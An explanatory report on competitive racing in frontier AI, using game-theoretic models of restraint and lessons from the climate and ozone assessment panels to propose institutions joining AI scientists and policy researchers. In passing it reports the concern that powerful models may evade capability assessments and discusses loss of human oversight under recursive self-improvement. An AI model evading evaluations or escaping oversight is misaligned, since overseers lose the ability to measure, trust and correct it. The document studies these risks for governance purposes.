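# Institutions that could join AI scientists and policy researchers against competitive racing

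## The AI race and the two groups of researchers

An AI race is a competition to build advanced artificial intelligence in which each developer or state gains by moving faster, even when that reduces safety. The competition is over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind compete for customers and researchers. Governments, chiefly those of the United States and China, compete for the military and economic strength they expect the best systems to bring. Several heads of the leading companies now say they would like to go slower. To make that possible, one set of proposals would have the scientists who understand the systems work together long term with scholars who understand law, institutions and diplomacy.

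### Why a developer may not slow down alone

Suppose two companies have models of about equal strength, and the first wants to delay its next model by three months to study behaviour it cannot explain. If the second also waits, neither loses its place and both get three months of safety work. If the second carries on, it takes customers and the revenue that pays for the next round of training. The first company does not know the second's plans, so it has to guess, and a wrong guess is expensive. Both may therefore carry on even if they would prefer that both wait, a pattern that game theory describes formally.

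The use of AI in AI research makes it riskier for a company to hold back when its rivals might not. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that progress had been drastically faster since about the summer. He attributed this mainly to AI systems increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a feedback he calls recursive self-improvement. A company that doesn't use its best model in its own research loses the model's help in building its successor, and can keep losing ground to a rival for as long as it waits.

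In September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to do safety and security work. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the pause came at "a real competitive cost" and that the company increasingly makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories work to comparable standards.

Anthropic's recent conduct gives a rough idea of how much one company will slow down on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a US law that would slow all frontier developers. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the law would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop the next ones. Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days, which Olle Häggström (2026) called hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how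 much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. The difference is what one would expect if Anthropic feared being the only company to wait, though competition may not explain all of it, since Anthropic presents the 14 days as a first experiment.

Developers do sometimes slow down alone. Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the announcement came days after a stock-market listing that raised $81.3 billion, and that smaller-scale research continued and will make up part of the lost time. Amodei also argues that competition can improve safety practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says that those companies then take more interest in the practice. This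 is an anecdote from an interested party, and Amodei does not rely on it alone. He now wants the rules in law, because a single company that ignores a voluntary promise could endanger everyone.

Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, found that the eleven weeks between Amodei's first and second essays brought a voluntary accord at the White House, but no new laws and no real enforcement. It also quotes David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, who called the plan "regulatory capture" because large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and start-ups cannot. A company's call for restraint may be sincere and still benefit the company, which is one reason to have people outside the company work out the details.

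The same logic applies between states, with less to restrain it. A government can bind every company on its territory, but no authority can bind both the American and Chinese governments. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that President Trump has cited the danger of China catching up as an argument for lighter rules. Amodei draws the opposite conclusion. He wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, so that the American lead lasts and gives American companies room to be careful. According to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*, an opinion article, the United States holds roughly 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union about 5. A lead of that size may well give the United States some room for caution, but it may equally give China a reason to hurry, and export controls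 meant to preserve the lead would strengthen that reason.

### AI scientists and policy researchers

AI scientists build, test or study AI systems. Many of those working on the most advanced systems are at companies. Others work in universities, public testing bodies and non-profit organisations such as METR, which evaluates models and investigates incidents. They know how training shapes a model, what a test score establishes, and how a model can pass a test and misbehave afterwards. They publish conference papers, benchmark results and the safety documents that accompany new models. University scientists answer to peer reviewers and funders, while company scientists answer to an employer that has investors and a release schedule and may forbid publication.

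Policy researchers study the laws, institutions and international relations that govern AI. They work in law schools, politics departments, think tanks and government offices. One of them, Connor Martin, wrote *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, the Council on Foreign Relations' guide to the incentives that could make a slowdown unlikely. He previously helped run the US Treasury committee that screens foreign investment. Policy researchers know who has legal authority over what, how earlier regulators fared, and what states do when they suspect a rival of cheating. They write law review articles, policy briefs, testimony and draft bills, and they answer to academic peers, funders and, less formally, the officials who might use their advice.

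An argument from the summer of 2026 shows what the second kind of knowledge adds. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a self-regulatory body for AI modelled on FINRA, which oversees securities brokers in the United States. The heads of several rival companies praised the idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, pointed out that FINRA depends on nearly a century of federal securities law and on a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, that approves and oversees its work. Frontier AI has no counterpart to either. Without them, a similar body for AI would be much weaker than FINRA, which itself has critics.

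The two groups overlap. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, began with technical research on AI safety and turned towards policy and communications from mid-2023. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by two members of its Technical Governance Team (Barnett and Scher, 2025), lists about 400 open research questions, both technical and institutional. They include trends in the computing power that frontier systems need and ways to win different governments over to an "off switch", the paper's term for the technical, legal and institutional means of halting AI development on demand. The institute favours an eventual international halt, and its choice of questions reflects that. The list is evidence that people can work on both technical and policy questions, but it doesn't show how many do.

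Inside the US government the separation looks more serious. Ramzanali and Lenhart write that recent state laws, executive actions and company proposals all assume a coherent regulatory regime, run by a public body with deep technical and legal capacity, and that no such regime exists. They want Congress to create a new expert agency, so they have a motive to stress the gap, but the FINRA episode fits their account. The two groups also work at different speeds. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares AI and political institutions to Tolkien's hobbits trying to rouse Treebeard, a sentient tree who needs a day to say hello. He notes that in four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A bill or a law review article can easily take a year, and by then the models it describes are out of date.

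### A question that neither group can answer alone

Suppose a government asked both groups at what measured level of automated AI research a slowdown should begin, and who would have the power to order it.

The technical part starts with what to measure. Amodei separates the use of AI as an assistant in research from full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human participation. Most of the interesting territory lies between those two, and a threshold needs a scale that covers it. One could count the share of research tasks that AI completes unaided, or estimate how much faster a laboratory works with its models than without them. OpenAI favours perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, as the basis for shared capability thresholds. Perplexity records how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), where pᵢ is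 the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came i-th, given all those before it:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and is hard to dispute on a fixed text. But companies divide text into tokens differently and train on different material, so a fair comparison needs a common hidden text and a common unit. A larger difficulty is that perplexity measures prediction, and somebody would still have to show which value corresponds to which degree of automated research.

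The other kind of test, which gives a model research tasks and observes how it does them, measures research ability more directly. Its weakness is that powerful models may evade assessments, a concern of Amodei's reported in NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* Any result would therefore have some error, and the scientists would have to estimate how large it is.

The institutional question is whose order a company would have to obey. The United States set a partial precedent in June 2026, when, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman consider this sort of "presidential regulation" less transparent,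 less accountable and less stable than a statute. Another weakness is that both restrictions concerned access to models, whereas automated research happens inside the company before anyone outside has access. State laws reach further into companies, but mostly to gather information. California and New York require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and Illinois will soon require independent auditors. Under Amodei's proposal, a qualified agency would set capability thresholds and could block training. Congress would have to grant that power, which would not extend beyond the United States.

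One might hope to divide the work, with the scientists supplying a number and the lawyers an authority. That fails, because the right number depends on the authority. Let D be the level of automation at which scientists think human oversight would break down, g the monthly rise in that level, e the possible error in the reading, and L the number of months between a reading and an order that a company has to obey. The slowdown must then begin at or below

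D − (g × L) − e

As a hypothetical example, if oversight would fail once AI did 80 per cent of the research, AI's share rose by 5 points a month and measurements could be off by 5 points, an agency that needed four months to act would have to start at a reading of 55 per cent. An agency that needed one month could wait until 70. If automation speeds itself up, g grows during the delay and both agencies would have to start at lower readings. Scientists can estimate D, g and e, but estimating L requires knowing how long hearings, appeals and court challenges take, which policy researchers study. Policy researchers also need scientists to explain the measure, because a judge will want to know why a reading of 55 justifies stopping a lawful business and may reject a measure that only its inventors can interpret.

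The proposals of 30 November 2026 each give part of the answer. OpenAI says the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on monitorability, meaning whether people can still follow what a model is doing, but it leaves "society" to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. In his essay, Amodei names the kind of agency that should decide but, as Diario TI observes, proposes no concrete values. Both companies employ scientists and policy staff, so lack of knowledge can hardly be the only reason for these gaps; publishing a number would also bind the company to it. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders instead propose a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Casar describes it as a ban on "AI too powerful for humans to control". Enforcing it would require a test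 for "too powerful", preferably one that can be applied before the system is built.

For now, AI companies decide for themselves when a model requires extra caution. According to The Korea Times, nine of the twelve leading developers have set thresholds for this, but they have no common benchmark and change their thresholds as the race intensifies. The article gives no examples of such changes, so that claim needs more support than the claim that the thresholds exist.

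### Bridging institutions

A bridging institution is a lasting body or procedure in which AI scientists and policy researchers produce something together. This excludes single conferences and committees that hear from scientists but write their reports without them. Duration seems to matter because, in the threshold calculation, g changes with each generation of models and L changes with each court ruling, so the two groups would have to keep revising the threshold.

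Two older concepts help to describe such institutions. David Guston, a scholar of science policy, introduced the term boundary organisation in 1999 for a body that works between science and politics and answers to both. It has three features:

- People from both sides take part, along with professionals who mediate between them.
- It gives them the occasion and the incentive to make "boundary objects", things that both sides can use for their own purposes. A capability threshold could be one, since a scientist reads it as a test result and a lawyer as the trigger of a duty.
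- It has a separate line of accountability to each side, so that scientists can object to bad science and officials to useless advice.

Guston had American institutions in mind. Clark Miller objected in 2001 that the model assumes agreement on what counts as science and what counts as politics, while countries differ on this and even on who counts as an expert. His objection matters for any body that Americans and Chinese would share.

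The political scientist Peter Haas defined an epistemic community in 1992 as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policy in that domain requires. It needs no office or staff. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, tests of which claims are valid, and a policy aim. When governments are uncertain, they turn to such networks, which lose authority if their members stop agreeing. A bridging institution can help an epistemic community form by giving people with different tests of validity a reason to settle on common ones.

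Four kinds of bridging institution bear on the AI race, and they differ in what they produce:

- Scientific assessment panels produce formal reviews of the evidence, written by experts for governments.
- Unofficial dialogues between experts from rival countries produce shared terms and proposals that officials can later adopt. Diplomats call them Track II, or Track 1.5 when some officials attend.
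- Joint research programmes produce methods, above all for verification, which means checking by agreed technical means that a party keeps its commitments.
- Government institutes and outside evaluators produce findings about particular models and the companies that build them.

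## How a joint institution could change a race

Assessment panels, dialogues, research programmes and testing institutes mostly produce information, which does not by itself stop anyone from training a model. To slow a race, a bridging institution has to change what the racers think is worth doing. It could do this by changing what they believe, what they can check about each other, or how much they gain from racing.

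Whether a developer races depends most on how likely it thinks a hastily built system is to fail badly and whether it expects its rival to hold back too. AI scientists are the people who can estimate the risk of failure. Policy researchers have more to offer on what the rival will do, because that depends on the laws the rival works under, who makes its decisions and how well it kept earlier agreements.

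Checking compliance requires both groups. Scientists have to identify the evidence that would reveal a secret training run, and policy researchers have to secure access to that evidence and define a breach clearly enough that both sides would recognise one. Penalties and rewards are mostly a matter for policy researchers, but a penalty deters only developers that expect to be caught, so this work also depends on the scientists' detection methods.

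### A game between two developers

Suppose developers A and B each choose whether to hold back or race. The payoffs below are hypothetical. Larger numbers are better, and A's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does better to hold back if B holds back (4 against 3) and to race if B races (2 against 0). Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint if it is confident enough that the other will show it too. Let p be A's estimate of the probability that B will hold back. Holding back is then worth 4p to A on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so A should hold back if p is above 2/3. A developer that puts p at 60 per cent will race, but it would hold back, without any law or penalty, if a joint institution gave it good reason to raise its estimate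 to 70 per cent.

The reassurance has to be true, because a developer that holds back alone gets a payoff of 0, when racing would have given it 2. It also has to be mutual, because B makes the same calculation about A, so A's confidence in B depends partly on how confident A thinks B is in A. Regular meetings that both sides attend can build this mutual confidence better than private promises can.

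Now suppose a lone racer gets 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the first company to automate its research leaves the others far behind. Racing is then worth 5p + 2(1 − p), which is more than 4p whatever p is. Even a developer certain of its rival's restraint would race, so trust alone cannot solve this prisoner's dilemma.

A penalty can make holding back the better choice. If inspectors detect racing half the time and a detected racer loses 3, the expected penalty is 1.5. A lone racer then expects 3.5 and two racers expect 0.5 each, so A should hold back once p reaches 1/2. With these payoffs, the threshold is always 2 minus the expected penalty. If inspectors caught only one racer in three, the expected penalty would be 1, and A would have to be certain that its rival would hold back. If they caught two in three, holding back would be at least as good as racing whatever the rival did. Raising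 the penalty from 3 to 4 at the original detection rate would have the same effect. Because the expected penalty is the detection rate times the penalty, neither excellent tests nor a heavy sanction has any effect in this game without the other.

A scientific finding can work like a penalty. Suppose scientists convince both developers that any racing carries a 40 per cent chance of a disaster that wipes out everyone's gains. Even without a penalty, the lone racer's expected payoff falls from 5 to 3, and the payoff from joint racing falls from 2 to 1.2. A should then hold back once p reaches about 55 per cent. If the scientists put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent, the lone racer would still expect 4.5 and the dilemma would remain.

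A joint institution's usefulness therefore depends heavily on which game AI developers are playing. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021) separates coordination problems, where individual and collective interests mostly align, from competitive races, where they diverge. It reviews government regulation, private markets and self-organisation, and concludes that none of them solves every collective action problem. A body that can only build trust would be useful in the game where a lone racer's payoff is 3, but nearly useless in the one where it is 5.

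### Conditions for cooperation

The rule behind these calculations comes from Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three were at OpenAI. Let a be a developer's payoff when both hold back, b its payoff for holding back alone, c for racing alone and d when both race. Their condition for holding back can then take this form:

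p × (a − c) > (1 − p) × (d − b)

The left side is the developer's gain from matching its rival's restraint, and the right side is its loss from holding back alone, each weighted by its probability. Askell and colleagues name five conditions that favour cooperation. The right-hand column gives examples of how a joint body might promote each.

| Condition | In the game | What a joint body might do |
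|---|---|---|
| High trust | p is higher | Let each side compare the other's plans with its conduct |
| Shared upside | a is higher | Run research whose results every member can use |
| Low exposure | b is higher | Give a developer that waits alone extra computing power |
| Low advantage | c is lower | Detect racing and report it to someone who can punish it |
| Shared downside | d is lower | Establish how dangerous a race between all of them would be |

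When a lone racer gets 3, changing any one of the four payoffs by one point in favor of restraint lowers the trust that A needs from 2/3 to 1/2, so the body could start with whichever payoff is easiest to change. When a lone racer gets 5, a is smaller than c and the left side is negative, so joint restraint becomes stable only if the body raises the reward for it or lowers the reward for racing alone.

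Askell and colleagues recommend correcting mistaken beliefs, doing joint research, opening development to oversight and rewarding high standards. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes more specific arrangements between companies. They could test each other's models, which would expose blind spots unique to one laboratory, or tell each other about accidents and near misses. They could also pool computing power for safety work, so that this work doesn't lose out to product development, and agree to pause if a model breaches a safety threshold.

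Some evidence from other industries suggests that oversight works better when it is backed by sanctions. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body, inspects nuclear plants and spreads good practice. Askell and colleagues report that it has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme. They suggest this may be because the nuclear institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor the programme and impose sanctions. A comparison of two industries can't establish the cause, but the explanation is consistent with the idea that compliance depends on how likely violations are to be detected and how large the penalty is.

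Their analysis assumes that coming first brings at least a moderate advantage, and they accept that this may be false. Later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If the advantage of coming first is weak, c is low and restraint is easier than in a prisoner's dilemma.

### When information raises the danger

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found in *Racing to the Precipice* that better information about who is ahead makes a race worse, whereas the other kinds of information discussed so far only help.

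In their model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability x, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest x − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. When µ is high, capability matters more to winning than skipping precautions does. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own system works, 1 − e if another team's system works, and 0 after a disaster. Here e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

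Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team would gain by changing its own choice. The simplest case is the one where no team knows any capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win. Against that, it has a 1/n chance of having won anyway, and in that event it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when

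s = µ / (e × n)

and if this comes to 1 or more, every team is completely safe. The table shows the probability of disaster that their formulas give for two teams with µ = 2.

| What each team knows | e = 1 | e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 23% |

A team that learns its capability is low will gamble, since it has little chance of winning safely. When all capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. The leading team always wins, but its safety level is only its lead divided by e, so it takes few precautions if the second team is just behind.

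Public knowledge can become safer than private knowledge when enmity (e) and µ are both low. At e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the probability of disaster is 67 per cent with public knowledge and 78 per cent with private knowledge. Having more teams usually increases the risk. At e = 1 and µ = 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk under public knowledge from 42 to 67 per cent, which is an argument for merging projects.

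In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues could reasonably say that teams hardly knew their own capability, because nobody knew how hard AI was to build. Developers now publish test scores with their models, so complete ignorance is no longer possible, and a joint body can only affect how much developers know about one another.

A joint institution should therefore be careful about publishing rankings. The model's warning applies to information about relative capability, not to safety methods, accident reports or evidence that a developer has kept a promise. A testing institute could announce whether a model passed a threshold without revealing by how much it beat its rivals. Contact between developers may also reduce enmity. Public knowledge at e = 0.5 carries a 23 per cent risk, compared with 33 per cent for private knowledge at e = 1, so meetings that halved enmity from 1 to 0.5 would lower the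 risk even if they made capabilities public. Nobody has shown that meetings can do this, though Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust and sharing discoveries, and note that secrecy can hinder both.

### Leaders and followers

Whether information is harmful also depends on whether rivals can respond to it. Teams in Armstrong's model choose their safety level once, but the two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) can watch each other and change speed at any time. A safety threshold, representing what safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a constant speed below the firms' top speed. Once the leading firm's capability passes the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits, and this risk can grow as the gap widens.

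When the risk is low, only racing can last. When it is high, only pacing can, meaning that the firms hold development to the speed of safety progress. In between, either can last, and both firms generally prefer pacing, but one firm can't bring it about by slowing down alone. In one example, a leader that slows until its rival catches up, and then has to race anyway, earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 for racing from the start. A profit-maximising leader won't accept even that loss of about 1.5 per cent. The situation resembles the assurance game, and a body that gave both firms reason to expect pacing could move them from racing to pacing.

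The gap between the firms also matters. In the pacing pattern, the follower always races until it catches up. The leader waits if safety research is not too far behind, but if it is very far behind, waiting is not worthwhile and the leader races permanently. A joint body would have a better chance of changing the race if it started before safety research fell that far behind.

One objection to joint safety research is that making racing safer also makes it more attractive. The worked game gives this some support. If research cut the chance of disaster from 40 to 10 per cent, the lone racer's payoff would rise from 3 to 4.5 and the prisoner's dilemma would return. Fudenberg and Koh's model helps answer the objection. In it, faster safety research makes racing less dangerous, but it also lets a firm that stays safe grow faster, and the second effect is at least as strong. In one example, risk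 is constant above the threshold, and a firm's profits rise at rate 2 with its own progress and fall at rate 1 with its rival's. If safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, pacing becomes possible at a risk of 0.5, and constant racing stops being an equilibrium above a risk of 1. At nine tenths of top speed, these figures fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Research still can't replace an agreement, because in the version where risk grows steadily with distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research is almost as fast as development.

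Their result on information conflicts with that of Armstrong and colleagues. If a firm can keep a new model secret, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more tempting. At intermediate levels of risk, firms keep pacing themselves only if this delay is short enough. Here knowledge of a rival's capability protects an agreement, because each firm expects the other to start racing once it sees a breach. That threat could matter between the United States and China, which have no court above them to impose a fine. Capability information seems most dangerous where there is no agreement to protect, so a joint institution would do well to obtain commitments before publishing comparisons.

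The time available to respond to a broken agreement may also shrink. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading and a following country and finds that a lead gives the leader time to respond, because a follower that breaks an agreement must first catch up. In every variant where the leader has any such time, it has less after 24 months than at the start. Inspection methods that are fast enough today could therefore be too slow in two years.

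Uncertainty about the outcome also affects the value of a lead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a 2026 paper on whether self-interest could bring countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, models a leading country and a trailing one. A country that races gains speed but accepts a safety level of 0.85, compared with 1 under a moratorium. The less certain the technology, the less a given lead guarantees victory. Scientists who are honest about what they don't know could therefore make racing look less attractive to the leading country.

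Developers also differ in how many others they compete with and influence. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues simulated populations in which players choose between safe and unsafe development and more successful strategies spread. In a short race between equally connected players, where unsafe development is one and a half times as fast, it prevails despite being against the common interest when the risk of disaster is between 33 and 78 per cent. Unsafe development became much rarer in networks where a few players had far more connections than the rest. The researchers suggest that regulators could influence a whole population by acting on a minority of it. For a joint body, this would mean recruiting the best-connected developers first instead of waiting for everyone to join.

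People in experiments behave roughly as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the best predictor of a player's unsafe choice was the opponent's previous action. Players who were behind also took more risks to try to catch up, which is another reason for caution about rankings. Both results come from exploratory analyses, so they need to be replicated.

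### Three risks of a race between states

Without using a formal model, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue against racing in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They argue that the United States would run three risks in a race with China: it could lose; the race could lead to war, possibly nuclear war; and both countries could lose control of the systems they build, in which case it would hardly matter who had come first. In the worked game, their argument would mean that c and d are much lower than supporters of racing suppose.

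Their account of how war might start gives a further reason to share information. Planes and missiles can be counted, but AI capability is hard to measure, so two governments may each conclude that they would win a confrontation. A shared assessment could correct one of them. But it might also show that they are nearly equal, which is when the leader in *Racing to the Precipice* takes the fewest precautions. A body shared by rival states would have to use judgment to weigh these dangers against each other.

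The essay also questions whether there are two racers. Rendall and colleagues say that China does not obviously talk or act as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and that the story of a race comes largely from Americans, many of them in the technology industry. If they are right, Americans are putting p too low, and Chinese experts in international safety forums could help correct the mistake. The evidence is limited because it concerns what China does in public. A government that held back because of this evidence and turned out to be wrong would get the payoff of 0. Others conclude from the same uncertainty that the more careful developer should stay ahead.

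Rendall and colleagues doubt that AI can be restricted in the long run, since better algorithms may eventually allow superintelligence on widely available hardware. They place more hope in joint safety research and in giving safety techniques away. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it did not want its enemy to lose control of a warhead. Similarly, a country that learned how to keep an advanced AI system under control would want its rivals to know too. Sharing such a technique would require scientists to find it and policy researchers to work out which parts a government could release without making its rival's systems more powerful.

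### What the models leave out

All the payoffs in these models are assumptions. Nobody has measured what Anthropic or the Chinese government would gain from racing alone, so the models can show how restraint might become worthwhile, but not how close developers are to that point.

The models also make cheating look much clearer than it is. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes an idealised race in which a safe move takes a company forward 1 step and an unsafe move 1.5 steps, over nine rounds on average. A real laboratory's decisions are not labelled safe or unsafe. Askell and colleagues point out that restraint comes in degrees, that a company may neglect safety without meaning to, and that rivals may disagree about whether it has kept its word. Fudenberg and Koh's model also simplifies the risk of disaster, because both firms can see exactly where the safety threshold lies. In reality,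 the location of that threshold is one of the main things that AI scientists argue about.

The models mostly treat a company or a country as a single player. In practice, a company has investors, managers and researchers who want different things, and some of its researchers might sit on the joint body. They could bring the body's warnings back to their employer or defend their employer's interests in the body's meetings. Governments are divided too, so a penalty that calms the companies may worry the ministry of defence.

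The worked example also leaves out the institution itself. It assumes inspectors who catch half of all racers and never make a false accusation. Suppose they also wrongly accuse one in five of the developers that hold back, and that these developers receive the same penalty of 3. Holding back then carries an average penalty of 0.6, and the difference between the expected penalties for racing and holding back falls from 1.5 to 0.9. This makes racing the better choice again, however much the developers trust each other.

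## Scientific assessment panels

The experts who write a scientific assessment for governments review existing research, judge how far to trust it and set out where the field agrees. In the two-developer game, a shared belief that racing is dangerous could be enough to end the prisoner's dilemma. Both developers would have to believe that the chance of disaster is above 20 per cent, because only then is a lone racer's payoff of 5 worth less on average than the 4 from joint restraint.

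Each developer has its own scientists and little reason to believe its rival's. A panel that both accept could give them the same estimate. Winning that acceptance is the hard part, and climate scientists have the longest experience of seeking it from nearly every government at once.

### The climate panel

Two United Nations agencies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, and 195 governments now belong to it. The governments first agree on an outline for each report. They and accredited organisations nominate experts, and a bureau of scientists elected by the governments chooses authors from a range of disciplines and regions. The authors, whom the IPCC does not pay, write a first draft, which other experts review, and a second, which both experts and governments review. Review editors check that the authors have responded to every comment. For the 2021 volume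 on physical science, 234 authors drew on more than 14,000 publications and addressed about 78,000 comments.

Government delegates then meet the authors and go through the summary for policymakers line by line, a stage that makes the IPCC unusual. A sentence stays only if the delegations reach consensus on it, and the authors can refuse any wording that their chapters do not support. Governments accept the chapters themselves, which run to thousands of pages, as a whole without editing them.

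A government that has approved a sentence in a panel's report can't easily dismiss it later as someone else's opinion, and it knows that every other government is in the same position. An assurance game requires this kind of mutual knowledge. In 1995, after Saudi and Kuwaiti delegates had resisted stronger wording, governments accepted that the evidence suggested a "discernible human influence" on the climate. Negotiators could take that as given when they drew up the Kyoto Protocol two years later.

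However, approval does not commit anyone to act. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of a report they had requested on the effects of 1.5 °C of warming. Two months later, at the climate talks in Katowice, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait would not let the conference "welcome" the same report. The report had more effect in Britain, where the government asked its statutory climate advisers to reconsider the national target in light of it. They recommended net-zero emissions by 2050, and Parliament made that target law in June 2019. Britain already had a target in law and an official body to review it, so it had an established way to act on the new evidence.

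Government approval slows the IPCC's reports and removes material from their summaries. The physical-science volumes came out eight years apart, in 2013 and August 2021, and the second could use only papers that journals had accepted by the end of January 2021. In Berlin in 2014, delegates removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income and cut most of the summary's text on international cooperation. Robert Stavins, an economist who had helped lead the chapter on that subject, complained publicly that governments had struck out whatever might weaken their position in negotiations. The full chapter survived, but few ministers read full chapters. These cuts are worrying for AI because a panel meant to slow a race would have most to contribute on cooperation between states.

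### The ozone panels

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators, spray cans and electronics factories. It requires member states to review the limits at least every four years and to convene expert panels beforehand. One panel covers the state of the ozone layer, another the effects of its loss, and a third the technology and economics of doing without the chemicals. The technology panel works through committees on particular uses, such as refrigeration or firefighting, and many committee members have been engineers from companies that made or used the chemicals.

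These engineers studied when a given use could do without the chemical and at what cost, which negotiators could use directly. Fire-protection specialists, for example, found that much of the halon in extinguishing systems escaped during tests, training and accidental discharges. Users could avoid most of these losses and recycle existing stocks for the few purposes that had no substitute. Developed countries stopped producing halons at the start of 1994.

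The treaty also made it easy to act on such findings. Member states can tighten the limits on a chemical it already covers through an "adjustment", which binds all of them without new ratification. In 1987 they agreed to halve CFC use by the end of the century. The panels first reported in 1989, and in 1990 the members agreed to end CFC production by 2000. In 1992 they moved the date for developed countries up to 1996. When a country wants an exemption, the technology panel reviews the request and recommends a quantity, and the members decide. The IPCC has no comparable role, because it predates any climate treaty and its governments have told it not to prescribe policy. The ozone engineers could make recommendations without much controversy because governments had already agreed on the goal.

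The panels can't have caused the treaty, which came first, and any of several other factors might have produced an early phase-out of CFCs without them. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, announced in March 1988 that it would leave the business, days after a separate scientific review had linked CFCs to ozone loss and more than a year before the treaty's panels reported. There were few producers, some expected to sell the substitutes, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed outside. A fund set up in 1990 paid developing countries for the cost of switching. Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) nevertheless gives the technology assessments much of the credit for how quickly the limits tightened, and the order of events fits his view.

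Methyl bromide, a fumigant, was a harder test for the same kind of panel under the same treaty. Strawberry and tomato growers had no replacement they liked as well, and American growers kept obtaining exemptions for about a decade after the 2005 phase-out date. Given this slower result, the panels probably sped up changes that industry could accept but did much less when industry stood to lose.

An AI company that slows down has no substitute to sell, so its position is closer to the strawberry growers' than to DuPont's. Better methods of supervising AI might change that somewhat, if a company with good methods could keep developing while others had to wait. A committee of engineers could then answer a question like those the Montreal Protocol's panels considered, such as how much of a laboratory's research AI can do before people lose track of it.

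### The International AI Safety Report

In 2024, while governments were still deciding what an AI panel should look like, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace held a workshop on the options. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), which drew on the workshop, argued that no single body could assess the risks on its own. Including every government makes a panel more politically acceptable but slower. A panel that relies on peer-reviewed research is more rigorous, but it misses the newest information, which companies keep to themselves.

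They therefore proposed two reports. The United Nations would produce a broad one over a cycle of several years, with member states closely involved, much as in the IPCC. A separate body, led mainly by independent scientists, would report every year on the risks of advanced AI alone. They named three possible hosts for this second report: the network of government AI safety institutes, whose future was uncertain; the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which was somewhat exclusive; and the International Science Council, which had weaker funding. The two bodies could share advisers and staff, but tying them too closely would slow the scientists down.

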